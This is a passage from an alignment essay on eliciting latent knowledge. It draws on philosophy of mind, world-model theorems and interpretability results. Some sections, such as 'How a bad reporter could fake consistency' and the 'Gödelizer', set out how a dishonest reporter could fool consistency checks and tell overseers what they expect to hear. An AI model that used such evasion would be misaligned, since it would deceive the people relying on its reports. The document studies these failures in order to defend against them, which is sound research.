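Part of the answer is a better principle of charity. Lewis says that we should credit Karl with the errors we would have made on his evidence. There should be one method of reasoning, M, that roughly accounts for both sets of beliefs:

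M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs

M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

The teacher has seen only a list of actions and a video, from which it is reasonable to conclude that the diamond is there. A charitable interpreter can therefore treat the label as an honest mistake without reinterpreting "diamond". The predictor has evidence about transistors that the teacher lacks, and the same method of reasoning would lead it to conclude that the diamond is gone. Siantonas (2023) proposes a different replacement for crude charity, on which the correct interpretation is the one that makes an agent best disposed to know things. This view also counts against attributing the teacher's mistakes to the predictor.

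However, Lewis's principle defines what makes an interpretation correct but doesn't provide a way to recognise one. To apply it to the predictor, the teacher would have to work out what follows from the predictor's evidence, and the owner built the predictor because people can't do that.

### Fitting every forecast

An interpretationist can still call the human simulator wrong, because an interpretation has to fit everything the predictor would forecast, not only the answers the teacher rewarded. For Lewis, the best interpretation is the one that does best overall, including in circumstances that never arise. The teacher's approval is evidence about which interpretation that is, but it isn't conclusive.

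After a hidden theft, we can interpret the whole system as believing that the diamond is there and honestly saying so, or as believing that it is gone and saying what the teacher will approve of. Both interpretations fit the reporter's answers, but if the predictor forecasts that the camera will show an empty pedestal once someone resets it, only the second also fits the forecasts. The principle of manifestation allows the second interpretation because it makes an exception for deception, and training that rewards approval would explain why the system's answers differ from its beliefs.

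Lewis addresses a further problem through a comparison with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as storing a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. If a defect in one calculator stops the state from doing what it usually does, Lewis thinks it still counts as storing the number, because the best scheme for the 58C interprets it that way.

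A hidden theft resembles the defect. In open thefts, some pattern of activations may lead the predictor to forecast an empty pedestal. In a hidden theft, the same pattern has no effect on the video, because the camera shows a false picture. That forecast alone would give no reason to think the pattern meant anything about the diamond. But under the best scheme for interpreting all the forecasts, the pattern may still mean that the diamond is gone. Unlike the seventh ELK criterion, Lewis's theory can therefore count information as knowledge even when the predictor doesn't use it on the input in question.

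This makes the meaning of a state depend partly on what happens in other cases, which is a drawback because beliefs seem to belong to the believer alone. Lewis accepts this as a compromise.

### Strange correlations

Even without a reset, a human simulator's answers can reveal that it is a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues show this with plans that repeatedly access one location in memory, a feature they call X. Given X, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defence, while people assign 1% to each.

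A video looks reassuring if the vault stops the robber, the tampering succeeds, or both. Given X, the predictor assigns a probability of about 50% to a reassuring video, while people assign only about 2%.

When a reassuring video does appear, a person who thinks that tampering and a successful defence are independent will weigh three explanations:

- tampering only: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099
- a successful defence only: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099
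- both: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The total is 0.0199, so the person gives tampering a probability of 0.0100/0.0199, or about 50%. The person gives a safe diamond the same probability, and gives both together a probability of 0.0001/0.0199, or about 0.5%. Only half of the plans with X produce a reassuring video, so the human simulator's overall figures are half as large.

| Share of plans with X | Human simulator | Direct translator |
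|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Reports a safe diamond | 25% | 1% |
| Reports both | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Would report both if the two were independent | 6% | 0.5% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the rate at which the human simulator reports both, but that is the rate among reassuring videos. Their method gives 0.25% across all plans with X. This correction slightly strengthens their argument, because 0.25% is even further below 6%.

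If the human simulator were a correct interpretation, the predictor would have to believe that, for no apparent reason, tampering and successful defences do not occur together. A better explanation is that the reports come from one model of the vault and the forecasts from another.

To penalise such patterns during training, Christiano and colleagues would run the reporter on many plans and record whether each plan has X, whether the reporter claims tampering, whether it claims a safe diamond, and whether the video looks reassuring. They would then penalise negative correlations between the two claims if reassuring videos are more common than people expect, and positive correlations if such videos are rarer.

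The check has to include the plans whose videos show a theft. Among reassuring videos alone, even the direct translator's claims are negatively correlated, because one explanation is enough to account for a reassuring video. Honest reports could also be negatively correlated if the vault had the resources to stop the robber or to tamper, but not both. The correlation coefficient would then be about −0.10, compared with about −0.32 for the human simulator. The penalty therefore has to depend on the size of the correlation, not just its sign.

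### How a bad reporter could fake consistency

A bad reporter could hide these correlations by adjusting the human simulator's answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that it would first have to work out whether each correlation was positive or negative. It could then shift its answers in the opposite direction, while keeping them compatible with the video, until the penalties it avoided outweighed the disadvantage of sounding less like a human.

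A little algebra shows how much room this leaves. Let *t* be the share of plans with X for which the reporter claims tampering, and *s* the share for which it claims a safe diamond. Half of the videos show a theft, and for those it should claim neither. If the two claims are to be independent, then

(1 − t)(1 − s) = 0.5

The direct translator's 49% and 1% satisfy this equation, apart from rounding. A reporter that made each claim 29.3% of the time and both together 8.6% of the time would also satisfy it and pass the test of independence, but it would report a safe diamond about 29 times too often. Every other pair of values that satisfies the equation would pass too.

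A dishonest reporter could even score better on the test than an honest one. People's expectations contain errors, so an honest reporter's answers will sometimes show correlations that people find odd, and a dishonest reporter can overcorrect to avoid them.

Working out the direction of a correlation takes the most computation. To learn which way people are wrong about X, the reporter might have to run the predictor on many plans, and if that took long enough, honest translation would require less computation. But Christiano and colleagues imagine a model twice the size of the human's net, while the predictor's net is a trillion times the size of the human's. The smaller model could find many of the same human errors with negligible computation.

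Checks across many randomly chosen inputs are harder to cheat. Christiano and colleagues compare them to a result in complexity theory, where a weak examiner can verify far more by questioning two cooperating provers separately than by questioning one, because provers who don't know what the other was asked struggle to keep a false story consistent. Even so, Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists. Their argument, which they regard as far from conclusive, is that otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, whereas in practice people also rely on other assumptions, for example that simple explanations are more likely to be right.

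Demski considers a stricter check, in which the reporter must also be able to alter the predictor so that it reasons as if some answer had been different. If someone makes the predictor suppose that the diamond is gone, the reporter's other answers should change to match. Simple human simulation fails this check because it doesn't use the predictor's reasoning. But a reporter could pass by writing each supposition in one part of the predictor, reading it back, and answering from a model of human reasoning altered to match. Demski notes that always reading from the same place would look suspicious.

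That suspicion depends on how the reporter works as well as on what it says. Christiano and colleagues likewise propose asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are modelling the same reality and that the reporter matches up the corresponding parts. One would then compare

Pr(finding this reason for consistency | H) / Pr(finding it | a random reporter)

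If the ratio is high enough to outweigh the initial improbability of H, the reporter is probably a good one. The human simulator does badly on this test because it searches for a consistent story, so its consistency would be expected even if H were false. Christiano and colleagues were more excited about this approach than about any other, but admitted they could not yet say what a "reason" was.

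An interpretationist can use this kind of evidence. Lewis's theory starts from all the physical facts about Karl. For Dennett, a reporter's internal workings can help predict how it will behave on untested plans, although they are not part of what makes an interpretation correct.

### When one interpretation wins

Suppose one interpretation is clearly better than its rivals. It accounts for the predictor's forecasts after resets and inspections, makes the predictor's beliefs reasonable given its evidence, and requires no unexplained coincidences. On this interpretation, the predictor believes that the diamond is gone. For Lewis, the best interpretation is "ipso facto correct", so there is no further question of whether the predictor *really* believes this. If the belief is also true and well founded, the predictor knows in the full sense that the diamond is gone. The human simulator's "yes"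 is then false, regardless of what the teacher thinks of it.

Lewis accepts that ties between interpretations would leave some beliefs indeterminate. But an interpretation can clearly be the best without being perfect. Karl can have a few beliefs that make no sense of what he does, and Dennett still counts the bars as real when some of the dots are wrong. The interpretation that the predictor knows about the theft could survive one strange forecast about a torn screen. But if the predictor kept forecasting a diamond after resets, inspections and tears of every kind, despite forecasting them well in other cases, that interpretation would no longer be the best, and the predictor would not have known about the theft.

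## Does accurate prediction require representing hidden facts?

ELK's existence assumption is that something inside the predictor carries the hidden fact. One correct forecast of a faked video does little to support this assumption, since a crude rule could produce the same forecast. Several theorems seem to provide stronger support by showing that a system that does well enough in enough situations must have learned a model of its world.

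Researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and video generators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". An important ambiguity here is whether the model covers only how vaults work in general or also what has happened in a particular vault. A system may have learned that corrupting a camera's memory produces a false picture without having worked out that someone corrupted the camera tonight, which is what the owner wants to know.

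### Watching an agent adapt

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision on partial information and receives a score. They describe its environment with a causal model, which is a Bayes net whose arrows run from causes to effects. The model also predicts what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. They prove that if the agent decides optimally under a large enough set of such changes, anyone who knew all its decisions could work out the model's arrows and probabilities for every variable that influences the score.

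The theorem has four main conditions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. Predicting a video meets this condition, but running the vault does not.
- No single decision may be best however likely the various states of the environment are.
- The agent learns what has changed each time, and must then decide well without further training.
- The changes must include every "local intervention" on every variable, such as forcing it to a value, and every random mixture of these interventions.

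Even then the theorem covers only "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable affects the spread of the score but not its average. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, one can still recover an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may omit weak causal links.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a guard must say whether the diamond is "gone" or "present", and scores a point for being right. An experimenter wants to find *p*, the probability that the diamond disappears when someone corrupts the camera. The experimenter tells the guard that someone has corrupted the camera and that, with probability 1 − *q*, someone has also bolted the diamond in place. The chance that the diamond is gone is then *qp*, so a guard who knows *p* will switch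 from "present" to "gone" when

qp = 1/2

If the guard switches at *q* = 0.625, then *p* = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. (If *p* were below one half, the experimenter would mix in cases where someone has certainly removed the diamond.) The experimenter can infer the probability from the switching point even though the guard never states it. The experimenter can reconstruct the whole net by repeating the test for each variable while holding the others fixed.

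The experimenter must know in advance what the variables are and how the guard scores. The theorem therefore shows that an agent's decisions determine the relations among variables that someone has already named. Friedl and colleagues build their impossibility theorem on the same definition of a capable agent.

### Watching an agent choose between goals

In a later theorem the environment stays the same and the goals change. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can see the complete state of its environment and receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the agent never acts at random. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads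 to another state, and P̂ the estimate that one can recover from the agent's choices. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 20% and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the truth. For goals of up to 1,001 steps, it is within 2 points.

This proof also relies on a switching point. For example, a robot might have a lever that jams 20% of the time. Its goal is to pull the lever 100 times and get either "at most *r* jams" or "more than *r* jams", and its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. A capable robot will choose "more than *r*" when *r* is 19 or less, and "at most *r*" when *r* is 20 or more. Someone who raises *r* one step at a time can infer from the point where the first action changes that the lever jams about 20% of the time.

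Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Its choices may be perfect and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments they can't fully see. It also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

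### Is the recovered model inside the agent?

Both proofs get all their information from the agent's policy, which specifies what it would do in every situation and for every goal, without examining its internals. A policy is a complete list of the agent's dispositions to act, so a dispositionalist can read the theorems as explaining what it takes to know how often the lever jams.

A representationalist will also want some part of the system to stand for the figure of 20%. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it would apply even to an enormous lookup table that lists the right action for every history and every goal. One could extract the figure from this table, although no entry stands for it. Similarly, a long enough record of planets' positions determines the law of gravitation without containing a statement of it.

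Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan, and they decline to draw conclusions about what the agent "knows". They point out that a network computes its policy from its activations, so its activations must encode the model too. But encoding in this weak sense doesn't imply that any particular pattern of activations represents the lever, or that a simple probe could find such a pattern.

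The lookup table is also unrealistic. The number of possible goals grows so quickly with *n* that no real network could store an answer to each one, so a network that handles them all must compute its answers from something much more compact. A stored model of the environment is the obvious candidate. The limited size of networks is therefore a good reason to expect representations in capable agents, but this argument doesn't come from the theorems.

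An interpretationist might compare these results with older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, which show that anyone with consistent choices acts as if they had definite beliefs and desires. Richens and colleagues object that one can fit beliefs of this kind even to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem avoids the problem by requiring the agent to succeed in the real environment. They add that if one instead assumes that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, the same method recovers what the agent takes the world to be like, even if the agent is mistaken.

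### What one environment leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what one can infer from watching an agent in only one environment. They make the task easier by assuming that the agent acts on a causal model and the model is right about the effects of the agent's actions in that environment.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. They write down two models that make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe among ordinary patients, but different predictions about patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Their equations give the following success rates.

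| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model would give ordinary patients treatment B. With the second drug, one AI would stay with B and the other would switch to A, and we couldn't tell from their past behaviour which one would switch. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI knows that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour can't rule out any decision. Watching it in several environments narrows the possibilities.

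These limits are consistent with the theorem about robust agents, which recovers a single model only because the agent succeeds under every local change. The vault's predictor has a low loss on the kinds of plans and videos in its training data, but it has not been shown to succeed under every local change.

Low loss on one distribution does not even show that a predictor's model has the direction of causation right. Suppose the vault's alarm sounds whenever a certain fuse blows. The predictor will forecast equally well whether its model has the fuse setting off the alarm or the alarm blowing the fuse. The two models' forecasts differ only when someone interferes, for instance by setting off the alarm by hand. Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to prediction only if the predictor's forecasts stay accurate under interference with every relevant variable in the vault, including those its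 owner does not know about.

The theorem about goals applies even less directly to the SmartVault. The predictor pursues no goals, and the theorem assumes an agent that sees the complete state of its environment, so the diamond would not be hidden from it. Cifuentes's extension allows for hidden states, but it still concerns agents that can achieve many different goals. These theorems also recover rules for how the environment changes, and the owner could not learn from those rules alone what happened on a particular night.

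### When telling two cases apart lowers the loss

A simple calculation applies more directly to a passive predictor. Suppose that in 80% of the cases where the video looks safe, the plan has guarded the diamond. In the other 20%, the plan has looped the camera so that it replays old footage. A predictor that can make sense of the action sequence can tell which has happened. Looped footage later shows a visible seam 10% of the time, and genuine footage never does.

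The predictor must give a probability that the picture will tear. Its log loss is −ln of the probability it gave to what actually happened, measured in units called nats. A predictor that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of plan should always give 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, and its average loss is

−0.02 ln 0.02 − 0.98 ln 0.98 ≈ 0.098

A predictor that does distinguish them gives 0% for guarded diamonds and 10% for looped cameras. Its average loss is

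0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9) ≈ 0.065

Telling the cases apart therefore lowers the loss by about 0.033 nats per case, and training will tend to favour a network that does so. But if a looped picture never tears, both predictors can assign a probability of 1 to there being no tear. Both then have zero loss, so telling the cases apart doesn't lower it.

When a tear is unlikely, the saving is about 0.32 times its probability. If looped pictures tear only once in 10,000 times, the saving is about 0.00003 nats, and a network of limited size may do better to use its capacity for something else. The incentive to notice a fake therefore shrinks as the fake improves, which is a problem for an owner who worries most about the best fakes.

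Even when the loss rewards a distinction, it doesn't determine what the distinction is about. Suppose a worn cable also makes genuine pictures tear 10% of the time, and the tears look the same. The predictor can lower its loss by separating pictures that might tear from pictures that won't. Separating looped cameras from worn cables wouldn't lower the loss further, so the predictor might have a single feature for both. One could describe that feature as "this picture may tear" but not as "tampering". Separating the two cases would lower the loss if they later looked different, for example if tears in a looped picture showed an empty pedestal. The loss forces a distinction only where it affects what the predictor will observe.

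### Belief states in small transformers

The general version of this argument comes from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of what optimal prediction requires. An optimal predictor must distinguish two histories if they imply different probabilities for the future as a whole, even when they imply the same probabilities for the next observation.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer doesn't know at first where in the cycle the source is. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the next must be the random one, so it has a 50% chance of being 0, and the digit after that is certain to be 0. If the first two digits are 1 and 0, the next digit again has a 50% chance of being 0, but the digit after that has only a 25%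 chance. An observer who treated these histories alike would predict the next digit equally well but the one after it less accurately.

The observer's probabilities for where the source is in its cycle make up a "belief state". If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances that each hidden state emits the symbol *x* and moves to each other state, then after seeing *x* the new belief state is

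η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that dividing by the bottom line makes the probabilities add up to one. Shai and colleagues looked for these belief states in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks only to predict the next symbol, then used linear regression to see whether the activations matched the belief states of an ideal observer.

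For one source with three hidden states, the ideal belief states form a fractal when plotted on a triangle. Using the regression, Shai and colleagues found a close copy of this fractal in the network's 64-dimensional activations. They still found it when they fitted the regression on only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled the belief states.

Another source emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. A network that tracked only what it needed to predict the next symbol could merge those states. Shai and colleagues compared distances between the network's representations with distances between the ideal belief states and found a close match (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be perfect). The match with distances between next-symbol predictions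 was much weaker (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the network's layers.

This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce representations of the current hidden state as well as the general rules. But it comes from sources with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the networks use these representations to update their predictions. They note that a hand-built transformer predicts the 36-state source perfectly without representing the belief states in this linear way. A reporter that relied on simple probes would miss the belief states in such a network.

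The theory also puts the problem of the worn cable in mathematical form. Infinitely many hidden mechanisms could generate the same sequences, so accurate prediction is not enough to determine which one produced them. Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent the states of a minimal mechanism that would produce the data. If the real mechanism has extra parts that never affect the sequence, the network does not need to represent them to predict the sequence.

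### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Correct predictions can also require very little knowledge. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

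Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, written as lists of turns such as "north, east, east", and asked for routes between pairs of intersections that the networks hadn't seen together. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. They then checked whether its predictions were consistent with any single map. If two partial routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations from both, and it should allow different continuations if they lead to different intersections.

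| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last two columns are scores out of 1, and a network with the true map would score 1. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's routes, it included streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors couldn't explain this, because adding them at the same rate to true routes gave a map much closer to the real one.

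Because of this incoherence, the shortest-route network soon got lost when the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 6%. The random-walk network almost always still produced valid routes at these rates. The theorems suggest a similar lesson, since their proof that a full model can be recovered assumes an agent that succeeds in many different circumstances. Both results favour training the vault's predictor on varied tampering.

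Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for the laws of motion in a transformer trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The transformer predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and looked for the formula that best described its predictions. Across five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In three of the five, the force did not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that had access to the planets' true masses, velocities and positions.

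This test is limited as evidence about hidden facts because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, while the force on the planet is proportional to its mass. Tracking the planet's mass would therefore have barely improved the network's orbit predictions, even though the network later needed that mass to predict forces. This may explain part of the failure, and it is what one would expect from the torn-picture calculation. The experiment also measures what a network learns easily from new examples rather than what a probe could find in its activations.

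The evidence from the board game Othello is mixed. Kenneth Li and colleagues found that altering a network's representation of the board changes its moves accordingly. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites that result alongside later work that found such a network's model of the board to be fragmented, and warns that probes may make an unsound world model appear sound. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues further trained Othello networks to output the whole board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal next moves as the true one.

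Both findings could be correct if the networks represent just enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. Two boards that allow the same next moves can allow different moves later, so an optimal predictor would keep them apart. Real networks only approximate optimal prediction, and these tended to treat such boards alike. A predictor could likewise treat a guarded diamond and a looped camera alike, even though the looped picture might eventually tear.

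## Is there a fact about what an internal state means?

Suppose the predictor has one pattern of activations for a guarded diamond and another for a looped camera. The owner still has to find out whether the second pattern means "someone has looped the camera" or something else, such as "this picture may tear". ELK assumes that such a pattern has one meaning (determinacy) and that each variable in the human's model is a function of the predictor's variables (translatability).

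People might be unable to say what a state means because its meaning is underdetermined or because it is indeterminate. The meaning is underdetermined if there is an answer but the evidence doesn't settle it, as when a coin has landed under a cup that nobody can lift. It is indeterminate if there is no answer to find, as with the number of hairs on Hamlet's head, which Shakespeare never gives. If the meaning of the predictor's states is only underdetermined, some reporter is the honest one and the difficulty is finding it. If their meaning is indeterminate, there may be two rival translations and nothing that makes either of them right.

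### Gliders among the cells

Christiano and colleagues work through one case of underdetermination, their Game of Life example, in enough detail to write both reporters as short programs. The predictor models every cell, while people see only how many cells are alive in each large block. The predictor's internal state is a list of possible histories of the grid, each with a probability. Every history obeys the rules of the game. When new counts come in, the predictor drops the histories that conflict with them and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

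People in this world explain the counts with a short list of objects. A glider has five live cells and moves diagonally, while another object has 13 and moves in a straight line along the grid. They call anything too confusing to classify "active" or "stable". They ask, for example, how likely a glider is to be at a given place and time.

Suppose four histories remain, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the glider is at that place in the first and third. The direct translator checks each history for the glider's pattern of cells and outputs 40% + 20% = 60%. The human simulator computes the counts each history would produce, then outputs what a person who saw those counts would think. If that person would be 95% sure in every case, it outputs 95%.

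The predictor's state is unambiguous here, since a history either has the five live cells in the right places or doesn't. But training may still favor the human simulator, for the same reason that a penalty on complicated reporters fails when the predictor's Bayes net is enormous. The direct translator has to store each kind of object's pattern cell by cell, while the human's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly with the number of cells. If the familiar objects are large enough, the simulator is a shorter program than the direct translator, and by a similar argument it can also be faster.

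This case is clear because Christiano and colleagues stipulate that the predictor's variables stand for cells. Even so, only part of the human vocabulary translates neatly, because no particular pattern of cells corresponds to "active".

### Eight dictionaries

A smaller example shows how much the training data can leave open. Suppose the predictor has only ten internal states, and a reporter is a dictionary that assigns each state a "yes" or "no" answer to "Is the diamond there?" There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such dictionaries. If seven of the states occur in training with correct labels, 2³ = 8 dictionaries fit all the data.

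| States | What has happened | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | The vault guarded the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 and 7 | Open theft | no | no | no |
| 8 to 10 | Hidden theft | none | no | yes |

The other six dictionaries answer "yes" for one or two of the hidden thefts. Correct labels for the last three states would rule out every dictionary except the direct translator, but the owner can't get them. If the teacher labelled these states from the video, all three labels would be "yes", and only the human simulator would fit. A real network almost never repeats a state exactly, and each new state doubles the number of dictionaries that fit.

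So far the problem is underdetermination. But even correct labels for all ten states wouldn't determine whether a state means "the diamond is on the pedestal" or "the diamond's carbon atoms are on the pedestal", because the two sentences are true in the same states.

### Rabbits, diamonds and eggs

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine gave the best-known argument that no fact settles such questions. A speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. A linguist could translate the word as "rabbit", but also as "undetached rabbit part" or "momentary stage of a rabbit", because all of these are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the speaker's word for "same". If they translate that word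 as "belongs to the same animal as", then "undetached rabbit part" still fits.

Noam Chomsky objected that the indeterminacy of translation is only the underdetermination that every science faces. Quine replied that translation is different. Two theories in physics may fit every observation although only one describes the particles correctly. But two translations can fit every physical fact about the speaker, including everything the speaker would be disposed to say, which leaves no fact that could make one of them right. If Quine is correct, complete knowledge of a network's weights and activations wouldn't settle what its states mean either.

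Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion with a device from logic. Suppose there is a diamond on the pedestal and an egg in the kitchen. Swap the two words, so that "the diamond" refers to the egg and "the egg" to the diamond. Then reinterpret "is on the pedestal" so that it applies to the egg if the diamond is on the pedestal, and to the diamond if the egg is. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is now a statement about the egg, but it is still true. The same device works for any reshuffling of objects. If π takes each object to its replacement, then for every name *a* and predicate *F*,

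new referent of *a* = π(old referent of *a*)

new *F* applies to π(x) exactly when old *F* applies to x

and every sentence is true or false just as before.

These arguments are less of a problem for the vault's owner than they might seem, because the rival interpretations agree about every complete sentence. A reporter that used "diamond" for the part of the predictor that tracks eggs would give the same answers as the direct translator, as long as it adjusted its other interpretations to compensate.

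Putnam also had an argument that allows interpretations to disagree, based on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". According to the theorem, any consistent set of sentences, one from which no contradiction follows, has a "model", a collection of objects and an interpretation of the words that together make every sentence true. If the world contains enough objects, they can stand in for the objects in the model, so any consistent theory will be true under some interpretation, whatever else the world is like. Truth of this kind is therefore valuable only if something picks out the intended interpretation.

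### A reporter that makes the teacher right

In ELK, the teacher's answers are the sentences and the predictor's network supplies the objects. Training looks for a dictionary under which the answers are true. Someone who learns to translate between two human languages can use pairs of matching sentences, so both sides constrain the dictionary. Here only the teacher provides feedback. A reporter could therefore reinterpret the network in whatever way makes the teacher right. One name for such a reporter is a "Gödelizer", and it would work as follows:

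1. It receives the question "Is the diamond still there?" after a hidden theft.
2. It predicts that the teacher would answer "yes".
3. It searches for a way to match "the diamond" and "is still there" to parts of the network so that "the diamond is still there" is true.
4. It answers "yes", which is correct according to its own dictionary.

The Gödelizer gives the same answer as the human simulator, but it does refer to the predictor's internals. A rule forbidding a reporter from misstating what its dictionary implies wouldn't exclude the Gödelizer.

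Building a dictionary in step 3 seems pointless when step 2 has already produced the answer. Training might instead find a way to construct suitable dictionaries without an explicit model of the teacher, though whether it would is an open question. A better objection is that people could require one dictionary, fixed in advance, for every question and every plan. The completeness theorem guarantees an interpretation for a given set of sentences, but not that the same interpretation will fit the next answer. Accidental matches would tend to fail as new cases came in.

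But if the predictor models people, one fixed dictionary that isn't scrambled could still fit all the teacher's answers. It would match "the diamond is there" to the part of the network that predicts whether a person watching would think so. Crude charity towards the teacher also leads to this reading.

Christiano and colleagues concede part of this when they warn that a reporter could "make up" the structure that evaluators are looking for. In the worst cases, identifying a familiar concept takes more complexity than specifying the whole predictor. Evaluators would then have to rely on consistency checks and on judgements about which interpretation's concepts are least likely to have been invented from scratch. A full definition of those checks and judgements would be a plausible solution to ELK.

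### Any network, any algorithm

Intervening on a network seems to give better evidence than finding a dictionary that fits. When researchers altered a tile's colour in the activations of a network that plays Othello, the network's moves changed to fit the altered board. Causal abstraction uses tests of this kind to define when an algorithm correctly describes a network. One writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables, then looks for a map between the network's activations and those variables. The description is correct if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

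Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is trivial if the map can be as complicated as one likes. Any network then matches any algorithm that solves the same task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
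- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give every variable in the algorithm a place of its own, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The theorem also considers only changes to values that the system could have reached from some input, as experiments usually do. The proof works because, under the second assumption, each layer keeps all the information about the input, though in a different form. A complicated enough map can compute any variable from that information. When someone changes the variable, the third assumption ensures that the map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires, so the map may be carrying out the algorithm's computation instead of the network.

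Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. To test each one, they took the value of a variable from one run of a network, inserted it into another run, and counted how often the output matched the algorithm's prediction. In the first task, a small network received four items and had to output whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect at every layer. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the space of activations, algorithms that start by comparing a pair did much worse at the third layer, which on its own could suggest that the comparison was no longer available there. A non-linear map even scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

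In the second task, Pythia models, a family of small language models, had to complete sentences by naming the person who receives an object. In one example, the sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, and then Kristi gives a mango to one of them. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but non-linear maps could still match them to the algorithm. The match was perfect for untrained models of every size. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

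There may still be a fact about which algorithm a network runs. The theorem proves only that a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare such a map to extreme overfitting. When they tested a trained map on names it had not been trained on, it scored poorly. The linear maps gave more sensible results, since in the largest model their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own skill. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear maps are the ones that reveal what the network is doing, but they say they can't justify it formally. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that it too had learned part of the task.

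The result therefore weakens the evidence from interventions but doesn't make it worthless. A successful intervention is weak evidence until researchers say which maps are acceptable and why. Researchers who study existing networks can defend linear maps by pointing to their past success, but a worst-case method must also work on a predictor that doesn't store its concepts linearly.

### Causes and uses

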